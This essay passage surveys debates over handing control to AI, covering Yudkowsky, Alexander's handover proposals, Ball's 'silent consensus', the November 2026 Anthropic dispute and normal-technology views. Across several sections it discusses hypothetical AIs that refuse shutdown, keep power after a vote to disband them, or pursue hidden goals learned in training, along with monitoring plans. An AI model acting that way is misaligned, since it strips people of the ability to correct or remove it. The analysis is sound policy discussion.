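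It is also unclear whether the belief has changed what any company sells. Investors who admire these ideas have backed companies, as Thiel did with DeepMind and Tan did with Verdon's. But an investor who wants profits and one who wants AI to replace humanity would both pay for faster chips and better models, so the pace of AI development does not show which motive investors have.

The two motives would lead to different decisions if a company had to give something up for its machines. A successionist running a laboratory might cancel research on keeping its models under human control, believing such control to be wrong, or let a model refuse to be switched off even when that cost the company money. Samuel's article describes no decision of this kind. She writes that most AI companies aim to align their systems with human values, and that the successionists she met want them to stop. The researcher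 on the balcony may well help to train models that put people first, whatever his own beliefs.

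## The dispute over handing control to AI

A company that trains its models to put people first still has to decide how much power to give them. People who expect superintelligence disagree sharply about this. Some would let it replace us, some would let it govern us for our own good, some want people to stay in charge of it, and some want nobody to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky once wanted to hasten superintelligence because he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent mind would do what is right. He later abandoned that assumption and now wants to halt development, and much of the present dispute is about whether the assumption is true.

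### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In 2000 Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence to arrive before any superweapon, partly because a superintelligence could have a conscience. In autobiographical blog posts from 2008, he recalled expecting a conscience to come with intelligence. He had thought that if there was a right way to live, a sufficiently clever mind would find it and act on it, so its designers did not need to know what it was.

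He later gave up this premise. A superintelligence might well understand human morality better than we do without sharing it, just as a zoologist can learn exactly what a tapeworm needs without wanting tapeworms to thrive. Bostrom later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the general claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Without the old premise, Yudkowsky's argument for haste fails, because a superintelligence that does not care about people could be worse than a war that leaves survivors.

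Yudkowsky didn't turn against superintelligence immediately. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) he argued that designers would have to build concern for people into the machine's goals. In 2004 he proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and then act on the wishes they would share. The plan would have given a machine enormous power, although he meant it as a starting arrangement that humanity's considered wishes could replace.

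By 2025 he thought nobody knew how to build such a machine. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Nate Soares, argues that developers train AI systems instead of designing them, and that rewarding good behaviour does not determine the goals behind it. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar provides energy, and people then invented sweeteners that provide none. An AI trained to please people might similarly end up with a goal that leads it to please them only during training. If such a system became far more capable than us, the first mistake could kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it. The book calls for an international halt to the development of such systems.

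The comparison with evolution is a good reason to doubt that the right goals will appear by default. It is a weaker reason for the certainty in the title, because developers can at least try to inspect their systems and correct them in advance, which evolution could not do.

Yudkowsky still thinks superintelligence is possible and would be overwhelmingly powerful, but he has dropped his principle of not blocking other people's technologies. Programmable Mutter's *Machine god metaphors eat your brain* describes the AI policy debate in Washington as a bitter dispute between people who take their framing from Yudkowsky's institute and those who want to reach the singularity as soon as possible, as Yudkowsky did in 2000.

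### Machines that govern for our benefit

In a 2026 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander separates two views that critics tend to confuse. Under successionism, AIs take over and either kill people or override their interests, which he calls very bad. Under "handoverism", people put their own interests first but conclude that aligned AIs (those whose goals match the interests of the people they serve) should hold positions of control. He finds handover plausible and objects to critics who treat its supporters as successionist sympathisers.

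His case for handover rests on the liberal view that the state exists to provide services such as public order and redistribution. He thinks people recoil from machine rule because they see the state instead as the highest expression of a people's life, and so believe one of their own has to lead it. He argues that we would let robots collect the rubbish if they did it more safely and cleanly than people, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently.

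A city can sack its rubbish collectors and call on the courts and police if they refuse to leave, but a government controls the courts and police. Anyone who wants a machine to govern therefore has to explain who could dismiss it, and the answer varies a great deal across Alexander's five proposals. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an analyst's newsletter post, lists them from weakest to strongest as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God.

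### Soldiers loyal to democracy

In Kemalist AI, Alexander thinks democracies survive because would-be tyrants need workers to run the economy and soldiers to run the army, and many workers and soldiers believe in democracy. Once AI can do both jobs, a president could seize power without anyone's cooperation. If several officials had to approve each order to the military AIs, those officials could still conspire to seize power. Requiring approval from 51% of voters, each with a private digital key, might work, but he doubts that any government would adopt it. He concludes that the AI soldiers should be loyal to democracy itself and not to any person or group.

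He argues that human control of an AI army is hopeless in the long run because the defenders of freedom have to win every time, while a dictator has to win only once. If the chance of a successful coup were 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for a century would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of avoiding one for five centuries would be under 1%. A handover with a 30% chance of going wrong would be safer than a century of such risk, provided that it carried no further risk.

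However, the yearly risk could fall over time. If it started at 1% and better safeguards halved it every ten years, the chance of never having a coup would be about 82%. The AI soldiers might also carry a yearly risk. If their loyalties had a small but constant chance of changing each year, the chance that they stayed loyal would decline over time, as it would for human officials facing a constant risk.

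The name of the proposal suggests another difficulty. Kemal Atatürk founded the Turkish republic, and the Turkish army later saw itself as the guardian of his principles and overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980 on that basis. Soldiers who defend democracy have to decide what counts as a threat to it. An AI army would have to make the same judgment if, for example, a government postponed an election during an epidemic, and nobody would be strong enough to overrule the army.

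### An AI president

Alexander writes that even with the army safe, corrupt politicians would still make the laws, and people might be tempted to let the honest machines govern directly. He imagines a constitutional amendment that allows an AI to run in the 2028 presidential election against four well-known human politicians. The candidate is Claude 10, a future version of Anthropic's AI model. It is cleverer than its rivals, cannot lie, has no wants of its own, consults people wiser than itself, and agrees with the voter on policy more than they do. He asks whether readers would vote for it.

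Alexander expects readers to reply that such a machine would have a hidden flaw, and he regards this reply as a refusal to consider the question. Voting for the AI does seem reasonable if his description is true, but no voter could know that it was. An AI with secret ambitions would run the same campaign as an AI with none, and Alexander himself imagines elections in which politicians use AI to produce “superpropaganda”. If AI could persuade voters that well, a landslide victory would be weak evidence of the winner's character.

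An AI president would also weaken the protection that the AI soldiers were meant to provide. Human presidents and soldiers rarely have the same hidden defect, so one can check the other. If an AI president and AI soldiers came from similar training, a single mistake could affect both. The company that trained the president might also be able to retrain it after it won the election.

The Parliament of Angels keeps more power with the voters. Each citizen has an AI that has learned their political views, negotiates with everyone else's AIs, and votes as the citizen would if they were better informed and had thousands of hours to spare. Citizens can override their AI on any issue. The proposal at the other extreme, which Alexander calls God, would have people satisfy themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned and then, as Teslo quotes him, prompt it to “please arrange the world as you see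 fit”. Teslo thinks Alexander favours this version, though she isn't sure she has understood him correctly.

### Objections from Teslo and Ball

Ruxandra Teslo's November 2026 essay mainly addresses people who want humanity to survive. She notes that a few do not, including the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who suggests that creating our successors might fulfil humanity's purpose. Teslo worries more about optimists. She argues that if humans handed control to AI, they would be kept in comfort but would no longer decide their civilisation's direction. She asks what democracy would then mean, when most of humanity would have agreed to the handover, and how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent.

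Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover and that the view is even more common inside AI companies, according to Williams (2026) in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*. Teslo's figure is informal, and no published survey seems to support it. It also depends heavily on how handover is defined. Someone might accept AI soldiers who defend elections but reject an AI president, and Alexander would count the soldiers alone as a form of handover.

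Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, makes a different argument in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture. He published it in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, and writes that the views are his own, although OpenAI also put it on its website. He argues that people could lose control without AI rebelling and without anyone intending it. He describes a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods better than any competitor that still relies on people. Human managers only slow it down, so its owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering. If the same happens throughout the economy, and then in government, people can end up with little authority over their civilisation even if each decision to delegate is sensible.

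Even modest commercial pressure could be enough. If two companies started at the same size, and the fully automated one grew by 10% a year while the one that kept people in charge grew by 7%, the automated company would be twice as large after about 25 years.

Ball uses "silent consensus" to mean the belief that humans will inevitably lose their primacy to AI, or at least that nobody can describe a convincing alternative. Some who believe this welcome the prospect and others dread it. Ball considers the objection that humans don't control the world now, since nobody is in overall charge, but answers that humans collectively still have primacy because no other species seriously competes with us for resources.

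He also refuses to defend human control by claiming that AI lacks real understanding, since he expects that claim to look weaker as AI solves harder problems. He defends it because human beings made civilisation and are its stewards. He adds that a citizen does not lose her standing because her neighbour has better judgement, and sees no reason why a cleverer machine should change that. This is his best reply to Alexander, who asks who would provide the service of government most competently, because modern democracies do not reserve the vote for the most competent citizens.

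But Ball's principle doesn't remove the pressure he describes. A company that kept people in charge out of respect for civilisation would still lose to one that did not. Only a rule that bound all the competitors could prevent this. Other industries have such rules. Airlines would save money by flying large passenger jets with one pilot, but regulators require two, so none can gain an advantage by dropping the second.

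### The quarrel of November 2026

The argument reached the heads of the AI companies that month. In *AI leaders push back on Anthropic vision*, published by Axios on 25 November, Mills (2026) reported that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Unnamed sources told her that some employees thought people would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. She also cited an old company slide that emerged in a lawsuit and described a “utopia ruled by god in a box”. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often advocated human control and that the company trained Claude not to undermine human oversight.

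Executives at rival companies had already spoken against handover. Earlier in November Sam Altman, who has talked of merging with machines, said that if curing cancer meant losing all “agency and control and voice in the future”, that was “a terrible sales pitch”, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that “we should not be okay with a ‘handover’ of society to AI”. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he also urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. Within hours Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called for a ban on superintelligence.

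Amodei replied to Axios on the day of its report. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces much of his post. He denied wanting people to surrender their free will and called turning over government to AI “a terrible idea”. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes faster and better decisions than democracy. Even if they were right, he would not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency, and he thought this applied “word for word” to government by AI. He considered automating particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, a separate question, and his view on it was mixed.

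Amodei denied a stronger claim than the one in most of the Axios report. The headline mentions free will, but the sources spoke of surrendering some decision-making power, and Amodei accepts that AI should make some decisions. His post also describes his own beliefs, which may differ from his employees'. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a copy of Axios's follow-up story, reports that people familiar with discussions at the company still described the belief as common.

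Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, checked the denial against Amodei's earlier public statements and found it consistent with them. The closest thing to a contradiction he found was the slide, which he dates to 2023 and doubts the company ever fully approved. Williams, writing on 5 December, does not believe the denial. He thinks it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and says other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. The disagreement is partly about how much weight to give remarks Amodei made before the dispute. Mills reports, for example, that in February 2026 Amodei told The New York Times that people would want AI to take over in “life-critical” situations.

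All the companies had money at stake. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its shares fell below their first-day price on the day of the Axios report. A newly listed company has good reason to reject a vision that most Americans dislike. Anthropic also sells automation, so it benefits from a distinction that makes automating tasks acceptable. OpenAI and Meta compete with Anthropic and would gain if customers and politicians thought of it as the company that wants machines to rule. Mowshowitz suspects that “top AI executives” in the Axios report mostly means OpenAI. Wang's call for the whole industry to change course would also slow the company that many people think is in the lead.

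These interests are a reason to look for evidence in what the companies do, though they don't make anyone's statement false. Amodei accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control “without actually doing anything different in their products”. A similar question applies to his own company, Anthropic. He wrote that he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its code in September, and that each version directly speeds up work on the next. The two statements are compatible if people still understand and direct the work, but Amodei did not say how much supervision would be enough.

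Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* raises a more basic objection. For a technology as important as Amodei says AI is, a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build it, but AI companies have already made that choice. Under the joint oversight he has proposed, several democratic governments would decide how people use the technology after it exists. If legitimacy matters more than efficiency, as he says, it should also matter when deciding whether to build AI. Amodei could reply that elected governments have had the power to stop AI companies and have so far let them continue. That is a kind of consent, but a weak one, because most people have never had the chance to vote on the question.

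### Tasks that add up to a government

Amodei's distinction works well for cars. Someone in a self-driving car gives up the steering but still chooses the destination. Ball fears a future in which people ride in a very nice car but don't control where it is going.

Some tasks, however, involve choosing goals. A program that ranks patients for surgery also determines who waits. Distributing resources is a large part of what governments do, and in a 2024 essay Amodei himself described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute them according to what the systems think it makes sense to reward in humans, perhaps based on human values.

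The change can also happen so gradually that nobody votes for it. Suppose a government makes 1,000 kinds of decision and each year automates 5% of those that people still make. After 50 years, people would be making about 77 of them. No single year would look like a handover, and Amodei might accept every step as the automation of a specific task. His distinction depends on whether people can still change the system's aims and take decisions back.

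### Taking control back

People could reverse a handover only if they noticed that something was wrong, agreed on what to do, had the strength to enforce their decision, and still knew how to do the work themselves. The table applies these conditions to several arrangements, most of them Alexander's.

| Arrangement | How people could take control back | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| AI drives the cars | Change the law and drive again | Few people remember how to drive |
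| AI representatives vote for citizens | Each citizen overrides her own representative | Hardly anyone follows the issues closely enough |
| An AI president commands human soldiers | Vote it out or impeach it | The AI is more persuasive than its opponents |
| AI soldiers protect democracy | Vote to disband them | The soldiers decide that the vote threatens democracy |
| A godlike AI arranges the world | Ask it to step down | The AI decides that it should stay |

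AI soldiers are the hardest case, because soldiers that could resist a dictator could also resist being disbanded. If they obeyed any vote to disband, a would-be dictator could win or fake one vote and then face no resistance, but if they always refused, the handover would be permanent. A compromise might require two votes by large majorities, ten years apart, so that the public could remove the soldiers, but not in a single election. It would still depend on the soldiers recognising a fair vote and keeping their promise to disband. Alexander compares this to the trust we already place in human soldiers, but admits that it would be "more final".

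Being able to reverse a handover is valuable even to someone who is fairly confident in the AI. Suppose there is a 90% chance that its values are good, and that people would notice and undo a bad handover four times out of five if they could. The chance of being stuck with a bad ruler would then be 2%, compared with 10% if the handover were irreversible.

An irreversible handover could still have very different results from succession. Under the successionism that Alexander condemns, people die or lose everything that matters to them, whereas after a good handover billions might live long and comfortable lives. But Sutton's milder form of succession, in which ordinary humans survive and become less important, could feel exactly the same as a good handover to the people living through it. Elon Musk expects superintelligence to leave people “like pet Labradors”, which could describe either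 a good handover or Sutton's succession, because a Labrador may have an excellent life but depends on what its owner wants.

The difference between an AI that rules for humanity and one that succeeds it would appear when human interests conflicted with something else. Suppose the AI could create many more happy digital minds by taking over the world's farmland, as Derek Shiller's argument would recommend. An AI that ruled for our sake would refuse, while a successor would go ahead. But by then people would be unable to hold the AI to the original agreement, so in practice an irreversible handover differs from succession only for as long as the AI's values stay as its designers intended.

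Some people argue for handover without promising that the AI would put humans first. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, argues for handing over to philosophically reflective AIs because they are more likely to answer moral questions correctly and less likely to commit moral catastrophes. The essay replies to the complaint that this would disenfranchise humans by saying that the world is otherwise likely to disenfranchise far more beings, including digital minds. That may be true, but an AI that rules because it is the better moral philosopher might decide that Shiller is right. Alexander's definition, which keeps human interests first, would then no longer apply.

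AI 2040, a scenario by prominent members of the AI safety community, shows how hard it is to tell whether AI serves people or rules them. Teslo calls it the most concrete account of handover, while Programmable Mutter describes it as one in which people “come to have gods as servants”. As long as the machines' goals matched ours, we could not tell from daily life which they were doing.

### Does anyone have another plan?

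Mowshowitz argues that no AI company has a stable alternative to handing control to AI. He writes that most of their leaders know the public does not want this, but that when they talk about human control and democracy, they are hoping that people and wiser AIs will work something out later. He thinks every alternative he knows of, except not building superintelligent AI, would either lead to something worse or quickly fall apart.

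Mowshowitz discusses one serious proposal for keeping people in control, by Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI. Barak wants to use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Aligned AIs would stay ahead of misaligned ones and prevent them from becoming dangerous enough to threaten the world. Barak says this will not work on the current path, and Mowshowitz points out that it would need a limit on the speed of progress, which Barak does not know how to set or enforce.

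The speed at which dangerous systems improve affects how long monitoring stays adequate. Suppose monitoring starts out eight times better than it needs to be and improves twofold every year. The margin would disappear in a year and a half if the capabilities of dangerous systems doubled every four months, but it would last indefinitely if a limit held them to one doubling a year.

Mowshowitz bases his claim on the proposals he has seen, so a better one could refute it, and he says he would welcome that. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, also rejects the silent consensus, so handover is not the declared aim of everyone at the company. But Mowshowitz is asking whether their plans would prevent handover, and opposing it does not show that they would. An OpenAI employee who posts as “roon” made a similar point, writing that handoff is easy to oppose in principle but that organisations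 converge on giving more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goals.

A halt to building superintelligence is also less stable than Mowshowitz's argument suggests. It would have to survive cheaper chips, better algorithms and every change of government, so its defenders would also have to keep winning. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because they think the alternative is extinction. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller might prefer Barak's plan, even if it could only gain a few decades. Either approach would require governments to restrain all the leading developers together, and some developers might not mind. Mowshowitz quotes Teslo as saying that some people building AI in San Francisco want an external force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own.

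## How mainstream and progressive AI advocates differ

Nearly everyone debating whether humanity should hand over control to AI expects superintelligence, and they argue about who should be in charge of it. Many other AI advocates want faster economic growth, better medicine and less tedious work, and expect AI to remain a tool.

Some of their critics call themselves progressive, which can mean two things here. Technoprogressives are transhumanists who want governments to regulate enhancement technologies and want everyone to have them. Political progressives may have no interest in changing the human body. They want the public to have a say over AI, and they want AI to make workers more valuable.

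### AI as normal technology

The most developed case for seeing AI as a tool comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, "normal" technologies that changed the world enormously without becoming anything like a rival species. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can and should stay in control of AI, and that this requires no drastic policies.

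Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is about how technologies spread. A laboratory can improve a model quickly, but companies must then build products from it, and organisations must rearrange their work to use them. Factory owners who only replaced steam with electric power gained little. The large gains came nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, once owners had redesigned whole factories. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, though it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. The survey is old for this field, but their argument is about the gap between trying a technology and depending on it.

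They also think “superintelligence” is incoherent as usually conceived. They focus instead on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, which humans have gained through tools while their biology has hardly changed. They therefore think the fair comparison is between AI working alone and people working with AI. They accept that people add almost nothing to a chess program, but expect few important tasks to resemble chess in this respect.

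Narayanan and Kapoor offered a test of this view by predicting that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters because they want people to control AI by auditing it, monitoring it and limiting its access to other systems. An AI that could talk its auditors into anything would defeat most of these measures.

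Narayanan updated the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul. He said the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He takes that possibility seriously but thinks people wrongly assume that self-improving AI, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence all arrive together. A machine that could build its own successor would still have to wait for clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

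His main example is software engineering, where he estimates that coding and debugging make up about a third of the job. If AI reduced the time for that third to zero, an engineer could do 1.5 times as much work, not ten times as much. The rest of the job is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result, and he says AI is not reducing the time spent on either. If it began to, the gain would be larger.

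Narayanan also rejects handover more firmly than most of the AI executives do. He said that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people is already dystopian, and that “it doesn't matter if that AI is aligned or not”. Scott Alexander would ask whether the machines governed well, but Narayanan thinks the arrangement would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy even if they did.

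Some readers doubt that the future he describes is “normal”. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which he seems to foresee chief executives deferring to AI on most of their big decisions. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes him as saying that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely. Humans would keep the rest because of “unknown unknowns”. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks *AI as Normal Technology* is closer to right than wrong about jobs but ignores how far AI might change what it means to be human.

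Narayanan and Kapoor also say they do not know what comes after the world they describe. Richard Sutton, who expects superintelligent agents to take several decades, could accept most of what they say about the next twenty years and still predict succession afterwards. The essay gives good reasons to expect a slow transition, but that transition could still end with machines in charge.

### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

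Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, uses the word “superintelligence” but tries to redefine it. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) defines his goal as very advanced AI that always works “in service of” people and humanity. He wants systems that tackle particular problems, tend to specialise in one domain and have limited autonomy. His examples include cheap clean energy, medical diagnosis and an AI companion for everyone who wants one. He writes that humans matter more than AI and should stay “at the top of the food chain”.

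His best evidence is medical. He reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, while doctors solved about 20% at most. The comparison somewhat favors the system, because the doctors could not consult colleagues or reference works as they normally would. Even so, a system like this could be extremely useful without being given control of a hospital or a country.

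Suleyman admits with unusual frankness that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer to how anyone could contain a system built to keep getting smarter. Yet he describes humanist superintelligence as AI that “can't open a Pandora's Box” and that will serve our interests whatever the state of safety research. He can promise this only for systems that stay narrow. He also acknowledges that less careful competitors might develop faster, so his plan depends on coordination that does not yet exist.

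Microsoft had commercial reasons to start the project. According to Fortune (2025), its agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence by itself and had capped the size of the models it could train. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interpreted the new team as an attempt to catch up in a crowded race, although Suleyman's essay rejects talk of a race. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes him telling Semafor that accelerating at all costs would be “a crazy suicide mission”. It also reports that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability, a promise that will be hard to judge until keeping it means losing a product or a customer.

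A reader who shared Suleyman's essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* on LessWrong thought it an honest attempt, but worried that if AI systems ever become conscious, the claim that humans matter more than AI could become an excuse to ignore their suffering. Suleyman's position doesn't require ignoring it, since a company could keep humans in charge and still take care not to mistreat a conscious machine.

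### Technoprogressives

Technoprogressives share the Extropians' hopes but not their politics. James Hughes set out the position, which he called democratic transhumanism, in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). The following year he and Nick Bostrom founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which became the movement's main intellectual centre.

According to Hughes, the early arguments with libertarians were about whether new technologies needed public research money and safety regulation, and whether fair access to enhancement meant providing it through universal health care. Access matters because a modest gap between rich and poor could otherwise become permanent within a single lifetime. If only the rich could buy a treatment that added 80 years of life, they would have 80 more years to build wealth, long enough for savings growing at 3% a year after inflation to multiply more than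 tenfold.

The group was never large. In 2007, 16% of respondents to the World Transhumanist Association's survey called themselves technoprogressive. If respondents were typical of the association's roughly 5,000 members, that makes about 800 people. Hughes reports that left-wing members as a whole outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one, but that libertarians and Singularitarians campaigned successfully to push the left off the association's board in 2009. He was on the losing side, so others may remember it differently.

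Equal access to enhancement does not settle what happens to people who refuse it. The bioethicist Nicholas Agar fears that posthumans would expect ordinary humans to give way to them, and concludes that society should forbid radical enhancement. Hughes argued in *Citizen Cyborg* that rights should belong to persons and not only to humans, which would protect enhanced and unenhanced people alike. The principle is attractive, but unenhanced people would depend on their more powerful neighbours to keep to it. Technoprogressives want a mixed society of equals, whereas Sutton expects ordinary humans to become less important. The outcome might depend on how well democratic institutions held up.

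### Pro-worker and public-interest AI

In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argued that companies can use AI either to replace people or to help them do more expert work, and that the balance is a matter of choice. Autor has used nurse practitioners as an example of what he hopes for. Their extra training, supported by better information technology, lets them make diagnoses and prescribe drugs, which only doctors used to do.

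Acemoglu and his co-authors think the present rules, including taxes, push companies towards replacing workers. They proposed equal tax rates on labour and on equipment and software, public money for research on AI that complements workers, rules on surveillance at work, and a centre of AI expertise inside government. In 2020, Acemoglu and two other colleagues estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25%, but equipment and software at only about 5% after the tax cuts of 2017. Suppose a worker costs $90,000 before tax and a machine that does the same job costs $100,000. With tax, the worker costs $112,500 and the machine $105,000, so the company buys the machine even though it uses more resources.

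Narayanan worries less about AI replacing workers. In Seoul he pointed out that the number of radiologists has grown, although Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted about a decade ago that they would be practically extinct within five years. When scans get cheaper, doctors order more of them. But this protects jobs only if demand grows at least as fast as output per worker. If each radiologist can read twice as many scans, for example, doctors must order twice as many to keep the same number of radiologists employed. Demand is not guaranteed to grow that fast in every occupation, and Acemoglu and his co-authors do not want to rely on it.

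Other progressives want public alternatives to the private laboratories. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, governments, foundations and companies launched Current AI, a partnership to fund public-interest AI, with $400 million in initial commitments. That September, California passed a law creating a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a language model whose training data and methods anyone can inspect. These projects have tiny budgets compared with those of the largest companies. They may produce useful public models, but they give the public no power over the models private companies build.

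Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) makes a related case for public investment. They want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. They prefer this to restricting which models companies may release, because they expect rivals to match any dangerous capability within months.

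### Five positions compared

For each group, the table lists people whose views it summarises, because none of the groups has a membership list or an agreed creed. Narayanan and Kapoor have no row. They want useful tools, as the mainstream developers do, and worry about inequality, as the political progressives do, but they do not expect superintelligence.

| Group | Expected end state | Place of humans | Who decides | Attitude to death | Main fear |
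|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successionists (Sutton, Faggella, Shiller) | Artificial minds become the leading form of life | Predecessors, who become less important or die out | Disputed: Sutton says nobody can decide for humanity, while Shiller wants voluntary change | Human extinction can be acceptable if what follows is better | People hold back something better, or an unworthy successor wins |
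| Uploading transhumanists (Kurzweil) | People merge with machines and live indefinitely | They become the superintelligent beings | Each person, for herself | A problem for technology to solve | Dying before the technology arrives |
| Technoprogressives (Hughes) | Healthier, longer-lived and more capable people in a more equal society | Citizens, whether enhanced or not | Democratic governments, with wide personal choice | Longer life for everyone who wants it | Only the rich get enhancement, or new technology causes a catastrophe |
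| Mainstream developers (Suleyman) | Powerful AI that cures diseases and makes energy cheap | In charge, with AI as a servant | Companies, working with regulators | Treat disease, with no promise of immortality | Losing control of the machines |
| Political progressives (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson) | A human economy with better jobs | Workers and citizens with more expertise | Legislatures and public institutions | Better and more widely available care | AI replaces workers and enriches a few owners |

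Kurzweil and the successionists differ most clearly in the column on death, though discussions of "transhumanism" often group them together. Hughes and Kurzweil differ much less there. Both want many of the same treatments, but they disagree about whether the market will bring them to everybody.

### Tools on the way to superintelligence

In practice, the companies in the mainstream row also pursue superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba among the companies that aim to build it, along with Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that says it will make nothing else. The paper quotes Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI was turning its aim “to superintelligence in the true sense of the word”. OpenAI also sells a chatbot that helps people write letters, so customers who want only that help are also paying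 for its work on superintelligence.

Amadori and colleagues use "replacement doctrine" to mean the view that AI will take over many human jobs while civilisation carries on much as before. This is nearly the opposite of successionism. A politician who denounced "replacement" could mean either view, and people who disagree with one another might applaud her.

Suleyman's preference for specialised systems is supposed to keep AI a tool and prevent it from becoming humanity's successor, but his medical example shows how difficult this is. Microsoft's diagnostic system coordinates general-purpose language models, and it got its best results with one of OpenAI's. Its specialised part is a layer of instructions on top of a model that can also write software or plan a journey. Anyone who wants an excellent medical tool built this way therefore has a reason to want a more capable general model.

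A company can honestly promise tools while building a general model, if it restricts what the model does. But the restriction is a policy, not a limit on the model's abilities, so a new chief executive or pressure from a stronger competitor could change it.

### Displacement that nobody chose

People could also lose their place without any company aiming at superintelligence. Dean Ball described one version, in which competition strips managers of their authority through a series of individually sensible decisions. Jan Kulveit and several colleagues gave a broader account in 2025. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises their account: the economy, culture and the state could each stop serving human preferences, until people were “unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes”. These institutions currently need human workers, audiences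 and taxpayers. If machines filled those roles, they would have less reason to respond to people.

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, and systems far less capable than a superintelligence can cause the loss. For example, a town would lose control of its health care if its only hospital came to depend on software that failed.

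Narayanan and Kapoor reply that badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and prospered, while Uber sold its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence and closed down. They predict that more and more human jobs will consist of supervising machines.

But the commercial case for human supervision weakens as the machines improve. Suppose a mistake costs a company $1,000, and a person can catch every mistake by checking each decision for $10. Checking saves money as long as the machine is wrong more than 1% of the time. Once its error rate falls to 0.5%, each $10 check saves only $5 on average, so the company loses money by keeping its human supervisors. Market forces would thus keep people in charge of AI only while it is unreliable.

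Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that some mistakes are too harmful to risk, and that regulation should make companies pay for the harm they do to others. Both points are right and support keeping supervisors in hospitals and aircraft. They help less where each decision is minor and the harm is that people no longer understand or direct their institutions, because no company has to pay for that. Public ownership wouldn't be enough either, because a government could own every data centre in the country and still automate its own decisions until officials had little left to decide.

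### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for “a prohibition on the development of superintelligence” until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The short introduction says AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, and contrasts them with AI companies' declared goal of building systems that outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks.

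The signatories included Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern AI. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Meghan, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon signed too. Acemoglu also signed, which links the statement to the campaign for pro-worker AI. More than 100,000 people have since signed, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

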